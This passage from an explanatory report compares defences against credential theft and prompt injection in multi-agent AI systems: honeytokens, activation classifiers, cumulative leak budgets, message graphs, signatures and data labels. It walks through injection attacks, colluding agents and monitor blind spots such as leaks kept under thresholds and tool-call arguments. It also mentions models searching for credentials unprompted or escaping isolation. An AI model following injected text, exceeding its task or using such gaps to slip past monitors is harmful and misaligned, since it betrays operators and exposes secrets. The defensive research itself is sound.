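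Tracebit then added nine kinds of lure, including false reports and slow services, to waste the agents' time or steer them away from real targets. With these lures in place, the agents succeeded in 13 of 70 runs. Eight of those successes came from ten runs with OpenAI's Astra, while four other models had no successes in a combined 40 runs. Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive, so its results with weaker models may not last.

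Honeytokens can also be useful against a company's own agents. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (December 2026) combines them with "inference hooks" to detect and stop agents that exceed their task or escape an isolated environment. A planted credential could expose the kind of unprompted search that Anthropic saw in its own models, which involved no hostile text to find.

### Comparing internal activity with a harmless baseline

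A search for a honeytoken in the output can fail if the model encodes or paraphrases the secret. An activation classifier looks at an earlier stage. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Chauhan and Revankar tested whether these numbers reveal an attempt to obtain a credential before the model writes anything. Their method has four steps:

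1. They run 500 harmless prompts through the model and record activations from eight late layers. For each number, they calculate the average and the usual amount of variation.
2. They record the same activations for a new prompt, at positions after both the secret and the query. These models read from left to right, so the activations at the secret itself can't reflect a later request to reveal it.
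3. For each layer, they calculate how far the new activations are from the harmless average.
4. A small neural network, trained on labelled harmless prompts and attacks, combines the eight distances into one score. If the score is high enough, the system can stop the model before it writes its first word.

The distance for one layer is

d = √( Σ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / (σᵢ² + λ) )

where zᵢ is a new activation, μᵢ is its harmless average, σᵢ² is its usual variance and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A given change therefore counts for more in an activation that normally stays steady than in one that normally varies a lot.

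The table compares this classifier with methods that read the generated text. The model was Qwen-7B, a small open model.

| Method | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for exact text | 0.73 | 8% |
| Search for similar text | 0.80 | 11% |
| Comparison of meaning | 0.90 | 9% |
| Llama Guard, a general safety model | 0.85 | 18% |
| Activation classifier | 0.998 | 1.5% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value of 0.998 means the classifier ranks the attack higher in 998 of 1,000 such pairs. The false-positive rate depends on the score chosen as the alarm threshold. With a false-positive rate of 1.5%, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare, as in the earlier illustration.

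The classifier clearly did better than these text methods, but none of them was a language model with written criteria for credential theft, like Anthropic's monitor. In a separate test on a mix of public attack prompts, the classifier caught 88% of attacks, again with a 1.5% false-positive rate. The full system, which combined the classifier with the other signals, caught 94% with a 1.8% false-positive rate.

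### Why a high score may not carry over

Chauhan and Revankar warn that the 0.998 figure is plausible only under controlled conditions. They knew where each credential was and chose which positions to measure accordingly. All the models they examined internally were open and had at most about 8 billion parameters. They didn't test whether a classifier trained on one model works on another. The method also requires access to a model's activations. A company that rents a closed model over the internet doesn't have this access, so the provider would have to run the classifier.

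A classifier can also get a high score by detecting the wrong thing. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a classifier to tell ordinary web page screenshots from those with a hostile banner. It reached the same AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner's text with gibberish of the same length, font and colour.

The classifier separated the gibberish from ordinary pages just as well. Its AUROC for separating hostile banners from gibberish was 0.489, no better than guessing. It scored somewhat higher, 0.718, for separating hostile banners from harmless instructions, so it may have responded partly to meaning. For injections in text, a simple calculation that included the change in prompt length separated the two groups perfectly, because only the hostile prompts had become longer.

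Li and colleagues used only 20 test sequences and a different task, so their result doesn't show that the credential classifier has the same fault. Chauhan and Revankar's harmless prompts also included legitimate tool requests and retrieved text, so their classifier is less likely to be detecting only the presence of extra text. A stronger test would use harmless prompts that match the attacks in length, style and mention of credentials.

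Researchers are still working out how to make such classifiers reliable on unfamiliar inputs. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports growing use of them as live monitors for agents and examines why they work better on unfamiliar data when the monitor follows the user's text with a short instruction describing what to classify. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses a classifier's alarm to insert text that guides the model's reasoning, instead of stopping the model. A false alarm would then be less disruptive, but the defence would depend on the model reasoning well after the warning.

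### Adding up small leaks

An agent can also reveal a secret gradually, without any single reply looking like a credential. Chauhan and Revankar's third monitor estimates how much each reply reveals and adds up the estimates over the conversation.

It measures leakage in bits, where one bit is enough information to halve the number of possibilities. A random character from a set of 62 letters and digits carries about 5.95 bits, so a 20-character key carries about 119.

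After each reply, a trained scoring model compares the real secret context with 16 false ones, known as negative samples. It judges how well each of the 17 fits the reply and the conversation so far. If p is the share of the total weight that it gives to the real one, the estimated leak is

log₂(17p) bits

If the reply reveals nothing, the real context should get a 1/17 share, which gives an estimate of zero. A share of 2/17 gives one bit. The share can't exceed 1, so the estimate can't exceed log₂17, or about 4.09 bits per turn.

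In the main test, the system had a budget of 10 bits. It starts removing suspicious text when the total reaches 90% of the budget and blocks replies at 100%. A single reply adds at most 4.09 bits, even if it reveals an entire 119-bit key, so the total needs at least three turns to reach either level. The system therefore relies on honeytokens and the activation classifier to catch large leaks.

This makes another of the study's results hard to explain. Honeytokens and cumulative scoring together caught 71% of single-turn attacks, compared with 30% for the honeytoken search alone. If the budget was the same, cumulative scoring couldn't have blocked any single-turn attack, so the extra detections must have another cause.

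An attacker could also learn more than 10 bits under a 10-bit budget, because the method estimates only a lower bound on the leak. The scoring model may miss a secret in an unfamiliar form and give the reply a score near zero. Chauhan and Revankar therefore describe the total as a practical warning signal.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) gives this idea some support. It found that the number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information in each reply. An attacker who keeps each leak small therefore needs a longer conversation, which gives a cumulative monitor more messages to examine.

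### Results on 50 artificial conversations

Chauhan and Revankar tested the cumulative monitor on 50 conversations they wrote themselves. Each had 20 turns, four to eight of which were attempts to extract part of a secret.

| Method | Conversations detected | False blocks | Average turn of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for exact text | 0% | 0% | – |
| Llama Guard, one turn at a time | 12% | 4% | 18 |
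| Honeytokens | 6% | 0% | – |
| Cumulative score, 10-bit budget | 90% | 0% | 9 |

The monitor detected 45 of the 50 conversations. With so small a sample, the true detection rate for conversations of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The large gap between the methods is good evidence that adding up leaks helps against this style of attack, but the other methods had no way to combine evidence from several turns.

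The absence of false blocks is less informative, because every conversation contained attack turns. In a long harmless conversation, if the monitor wrongly added an average of 0.1 bits per turn, it would use up the 10-bit budget after 100 turns. A larger budget would delay this but let more of a secret out before the monitor responded.

In the conversations that the monitor missed, the attack turns came early and the exchange ended before the total reached the threshold. Other work suggests that early leaks are common. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, 60.5% of first disclosures happened in the first three turns of conversations that lasted up to 20. *Loose Lips* (2026) studied six-turn conversations and found that leakage usually peaked in the first or second turn.

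These studies measured when agents disclose private information, not how an attacker would extract a key gradually. But they suggest that a monitor built for slow leaks would miss much of what agents reveal in conversation. The prototype keeps a separate total for each conversation, so a new session starts from zero unless the company stores the earlier total.

### Credentials in tool calls

Chauhan and Revankar left out credentials that travel in tool-call arguments, an omission they call a "severe structural blind spot". These arguments are a central channel for leaks from agents. In the four-agent example, the key leaves the company in the mail agent's tool call, and AgentLeak found sensitive data in tool arguments in most of the runs it sampled. A monitor that reads only the agents' conversation could miss the step that completes the theft.

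Chauhan and Revankar suggest checking tool arguments for honeytokens and adding up the leaks in those arguments before a call runs. Checking for honeytokens is easier, because a program can search an argument for a fake key much as it searches a reply. Dreadnode's *Honeytoken Probing (RCE & Data Exfil)*, the manual for a security testing product, describes searching both tool calls and replies. The program first converts common encodings to a standard form, so it can recognise a honeytoken that the agent has encoded.

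The other two signals would be harder to adapt. An activation classifier measures the model before it writes, so it could in principle work for both replies and tool calls. But agents often use credentials in tool calls for legitimate reasons. Leaving such calls out of the harmless baseline might cause the classifier to flag ordinary logins, while including them might make a theft look less unusual. A monitor using a cumulative score would also have to consider the destination, because a normal login sends out the whole credential too.

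## Tracing messages across agents

A company that gets a honeytoken alarm knows that a key has leaked, but not which message caused the leak. To find out, an investigator has to trace the messages from agent to agent. Records of these messages can also expose attacks in which no single step looks wrong. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying et al., 2026) gives the example of one agent that reads sensitive data, another that rewrites it and a third that sends it out. Each agent does an ordinary office task, and the theft becomes visible only when someone looks at the three steps together.

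Monitors that judge each agent separately can miss attacks that involve several agents, as ORBIT's monitors did when agents colluded. The best evidence of these attacks may be which agent contacted which, and in what order, as in Microsoft's relay attack through an intermediary.

### A map of permitted messages

An operator can look for such patterns by drawing a graph in which each agent or tool is a point and each permitted message or tool call is an arrow between two points. Software then compares every run with the graph and reports any message or tool call that has no matching arrow.

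In the four-agent example, the employee has an arrow to the orchestrator. The orchestrator has arrows to and from the research, coding and mail agents, which have no arrows between them. The research agent can reach public web pages, the coding agent can reach the code and the test program, and the mail agent can reach the mail service. Only the test program has an arrow to the variable that holds the key.

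| Hostile step | Unexpected link? |
|---|---|
| Research agent passes the extra step to the orchestrator | No |
| Orchestrator passes it to the coding agent | No |
| Coding agent reads the key | Yes, if the map shows individual variables |
| Coding agent sends the key to the orchestrator | No |
| Orchestrator sends the key and a second address to the mail agent | No |
| Mail agent writes to the outside address | Yes, if the map shows approved recipients |

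A map of the agents alone would look the same in the innocent and hostile runs, because every message between agents follows a permitted route in both. The map would work better against an attack in which the web page persuaded the research agent to contact the coding agent directly, which is not a permitted route. Adding variables and recipients makes the map more useful, but someone has to keep it up to date, or a message to the team leader's new colleague will set off a false alarm.

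### SentinelAgent

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds a monitor around such a graph. A language model drafts a list of normal and dangerous routes through the system, based on its design, and security staff correct the list. While the agents work, the monitor checks whether each one keeps to its role, whether each message shows signs of injection, and whether the route so far matches a known attack. If only the route looks suspicious, the monitor repeats the other two checks with a lower alarm threshold. If they still find nothing, a person decides.

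The evidence comes from two case studies, one of which used an email assistant whose agents sort, summarise and answer mail. In one attack, a stranger's email led the assistant to forward a malicious link to someone else. In another, a stranger asked what the user was doing, and the assistant checked the calendar and revealed a private dinner. Both attacks followed routes that harmless mail also takes, so the monitor had to rely on the content of the messages and tool calls.

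The other case study used Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft. A hostile text file led the orchestrator to have a program run, and the program uploaded a settings file to an outside server. This time the route differed from all the harmless ones because it continued from the code tool to another tool. Judging from the published log, the text file also appears to have contained a fake user approval. A provenance record would have shown that this approval came from a file.

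He and colleagues report that the monitor detected the attacks in both systems. But they produced the email runs themselves and give no detection rate or false-positive rate. The case studies show that the method can work on attacks its designers anticipated, which is weaker evidence than the "strong empirical support" they claim.

### A test of four defences

*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, by Paul and Nandy, evaluates several defences, including one based on SentinelAgent's graph. They built a six-agent system to analyse financial documents, with an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tested 14 attack methods on it, using 50 attack texts for each, and counted an attack as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted role.

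Three of the methods attacked through the user's input, four through tool results and four through messages between agents. The other three disrupted the orchestrator's coordination, for example by making it send sensitive work to the wrong agent. Paul and Nandy ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest of the three rates, so each result describes the model most vulnerable to that method. Newer models have since replaced all three.

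| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on text entering or leaving each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools restricted by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual message flows | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
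| All four together | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Detecting unusual flows worked well against attacks on the orchestrator's coordination but had little effect on attacks through messages. This may be because, as in the four-agent example, sending work to the wrong agent creates an unexpected link, while a poisoned message can follow a normal route without creating one.

Together, the defences added 225 milliseconds to a job that normally took 4.8 seconds. The model that checked text for hidden instructions had a false-positive rate of 2.3%.

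Several of the figures don't fit together. Paul and Nandy say that the combined defences reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, counting each attack method equally. The last row of their table gives a different result:

(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%

The same calculation reproduces their starting figure of 31.2%, so the weighting doesn't explain the difference. If the table is right, the headline figure makes the defences look slightly worse than they were.

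A larger problem is that the 2.8% average success rate reported for attacks with signing looks too low. Paul and Nandy say that signing stops three of the four attacks through messages. The fourth, which floods an agent with text until it loses track of its instructions, succeeded 28% of the time. If signing stopped the other three completely and left this one unchanged, the average would be 7%.

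The average rates of 2.8% and 1.2% also don't fit the stated number of attempts. With 50 attempts for each of four methods, the average must be a multiple of 0.5%, so either the tests with defences used a different number of attempts or the figures contain errors. Checking text at every agent's boundary also left message attacks at exactly 31%, which is odd because the checks included a length limit meant to stop flooding. The defences may still be useful, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

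### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code that a sender computes from a message and a private key. The receiver checks it with the matching public key. A valid signature proves which key signed the message and that the message has not changed since, but not that the sender was honest or uncompromised.

This makes the 2.8% hard to explain even without the arithmetic. In one of the attacks that signing supposedly stops, a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output. The agent doesn't need to forge anything, because the system signs its message as usual. Perhaps the researchers inserted hostile messages from outside the signing system, in which case they measured protection against forgery. Receivers could also have used the record of origin to reject text from outside sources, but Paul and Nandy describe them rejecting only unsigned messages.

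*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the distinction. An orchestrator turned a user's request into a list of requirements, other agents proposed settings, and a final agent combined them. A program then checked the decision against the list. The attacker either changed the list on its way to the other agents or added one line to the request before the orchestrator wrote the list. The table shows how often the system carried out a decision that broke one of the user's real requirements.

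| Model | Signed list, no attack | Unsigned list changed on the way | Signed list changed on the way | Request changed before signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 79.2% | 0% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 50.0% | 0% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 91.7% | 0% | 97.2% |

Signing completely stopped changes in transit, because the system refused to act on a list with a broken signature. The attacker could still block the work. When the attack came before signing, every bad signed decision came from a list that was already wrong when it was signed, so the signature protected the attacker's version.

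The researchers fixed their main hypotheses before running the models, so their evidence is stronger than Paul and Nandy's. But the tasks were artificial and the models were small, so the rates don't apply directly to credential theft in larger systems.

Chen and colleagues also designed checks to run before signing, such as comparing the list with the user's own words. In a replay of the recorded runs, the checks blocked every bad decision caused by the added line, but they also blocked 11.1% to 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model. The researchers based some of the rules on the same attack texts, so the checks would probably do worse against unfamiliar attacks.

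In the four-agent example, too, the attack comes before signing, so every signature would be valid. Signatures also need to cover every route into an agent. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) notes that signing only an agent's stored memories does nothing about false authority claims in tool results. A2A lets organisations sign agent cards, but Chen and colleagues point out that it has no equivalent signature field for messages.

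### Evidence from a log the agent cannot write

A provenance log is more useful if the agents it covers can't alter it. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a system in which a separate service holds all the signing keys and records each agent's tool calls. When an agent claims that a test passed or a person approved a refund, it attaches the relevant records. The receiver treats the claim as proven only if the evidence came from a source other than that agent.

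Ghosh tested this on 926 messages, 712 of which contained false claims. The system accepted 10 of the 712, or 1.4%. In all 10, the evidence was real but out of date, because a test that had passed failed after the code changed. Plain A2A, which has no way to check such claims, accepted all 712. Ghosh designed both the system and the test, and attackers might find kinds of false claim that the test left out.

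This approach would help against Microsoft's invented audit, because the attacker's accounts would have had no record of a real person approving it. It would help less in the four-agent example, where the research agent could prove that it had fetched the documentation page but not that the page's instructions were safe. Ghosh acknowledges that a compromised agent can still request anything its permissions allow, and that the system fails if an attacker controls the service that keeps the log.

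### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels data and carries the labels along as agents copy, combine and rewrite it. The labels mark whether data is secret and whether it came from an untrusted source. Before a tool call runs, software outside the model checks the labels against fixed rules, such as a ban on sending secret data outside the company.

In the hostile run, the key would start with a "secret" label. The coding agent's message, the orchestrator's report and the email would all inherit that label. The software would block the email to the outside address even if an agent had encoded the key, because the label doesn't depend on the wording.

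It is hard to decide which labels a model's output should have. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) explains that ordinary tracking methods, designed for conventional programs, fail when a model paraphrases text. Text can also influence a decision without any of its words appearing in the result, or affect a later session through memory. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses a safe rule that gives the output every label found in the input. But this can be too cautious, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls passing labels through language models an open problem.

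In the innocent run, the documentation comes from an untrusted website, so the summary, the code edits and the report would all become untrusted. A rule that stopped untrusted text from influencing code would also block this harmless update.

#### Evidence from SafeFlow

SafeFlow carries labels between agents and holds back irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until it has checked the whole route. Across four benchmarks, it reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. The false-positive rate rose from 0.8–2.2% to 4.6–7.2%, depending on the benchmark.

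When Dai and colleagues let only three of the seven kinds of label pass between agents, attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time. Attacks designed to evade the system succeeded about as often, at 22.7%. SafeFlow can also fail if the log lacks a link between two steps, because the label then never reaches the final action.

Attacks spread over several agents succeeded about 3 to 4 percentage points more often against SafeFlow than attacks visible in one place. Against GuardAgent, which doesn't follow data across agents, the difference was 4 to 5 points. These results give only limited support to the idea that spreading an attack makes it much harder to stop. Many of the tests involved harmful requests from users, so they may not show how much spreading helps an attacker who plants text on a web page.

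#### How the layout affects the spread of labels

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how "sensitive" labels spread, without running any language models. They measured the share of tool calls that ended up with the label, assuming that a cautious system would block many of these calls.

Labels spread further when messages had to pass through intermediaries. When four of a task's 20 calls were sensitive, the share of labelled calls was about 5 percentage points higher with a central orchestrator than when agents could contact each other directly wherever the task required it. The orchestrator picked up labels from one agent's data and passed them on with the next message.

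Direct links between agents reduce this problem but give the company more to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Gregory and colleagues found that giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the spread of labels. No layout prevented it completely, so a useful system also needs a safe way to remove labels. For example, the company could let the orchestrator's report go to the team leader once a program has confirmed that it contains no credentials.

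### Reducing what needs watching

A company can avoid some of these problems by keeping sensitive data away from the models. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a design in which the planning model sees only the name of a stored value, such as "document 1". An isolated model can read the document, and software passes the value to a tool without showing it to the planner. In the four-agent example, the test program already gets the key without the coding agent's help. If the company also stopped the coding agent from reading the variable, the company wouldn't have to search every later message for the key.

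Restricted permissions have a similar effect. If the mail agent could write only to company addresses, the company wouldn't need a monitor to judge its outside emails. *Bounded Agents* (2026) applies this to delegation. At each handoff, the receiving agent gets only the permissions that both the delegating agent and its own role allow. Software outside the model calculates these permissions, so an agent can't get more by arguing for them.

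Permissions don't replace tracking, because an agent can misuse access it needs for its job. Restricting tools by role stopped every attempt to gain extra privileges in Paul and Nandy's tests, yet attacks through messages still succeeded 31% of the time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends using labels in addition to restricted permissions.

### Hop limits and quarantine

A hop limit caps how many times agents can pass on a task or message. In *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity system for agents, a task can pass through three delegations by default, and each must include a reason. A limit of three might have protected some of the six agents that Microsoft's self-spreading message reached, but only if the platform counted each time an agent forwarded the message. A limit on delegated authority alone would not have applied, because the agents used their own permissions.

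The four-agent attack would pass such a limit, because the orchestrator delegates directly to the coding and mail agents. A limit on all messages could stop the attack but would also stop the innocent run, which uses the same route.

Quarantine isolates an agent after an alarm. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), this means cutting all links to and from the flagged agent. *SAIGuard* (2026) warns that quarantine can come too late, because a detector that waits for an agent's output may not act until the damage is irreversible. SAIGuard instead simulates how a message would affect the system before the agents act on it.

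*INFA-Guard* (2026) distinguishes agents that start an attack from those that become infected, and tries to return the infected ones to normal. The coding agent in the example is honest but misled, so clearing its context window might be enough to restore it. The company would also have to block the web page, or the research agent could read it again. Quarantining the orchestrator would stop all the work, so a false alarm about that agent would be especially disruptive.

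### Shared identifiers and the cost of central logs

Investigators need a shared trace identifier to connect the steps of an attack. Software creates this code for the employee's request and attaches it to every later message and tool call. This would partly solve the problem Nguyen and colleagues describe, that no single screen shows the whole chain. Each log entry should also identify the entry that led to it, because a shared identifier shows that two events belong to the same job but not that one caused the other.

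Some links will still be missing. If hostile text stays in an agent's memory and takes effect a week later, the job it affects will have a different identifier unless the memory system kept the old one. Organisations whose agents work together would also have to agree on a format and share enough of their logs to follow the chain.

A central log can itself become a target. SentinelAgent's published runs contain the full text of emails and details from a calendar. If the operator hasn't masked credentials, anyone who can read the log can steal them without attacking an agent. Employees may also object to a permanent record of everything they ask an agent to do.

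Ghosh's system reduces this exposure by letting an agent prove selected details of a tool call while keeping the rest hidden. A company can also replace credentials in its log with fingerprints, which are codes computed from the original values. Investigators can then see that the same key appeared in several messages without reading the key itself. This works well for long random keys, but less well for short values such as social security numbers. A thief who stole the log could find those by trying every possibility, unless computing the fingerprints required a separate secret key.
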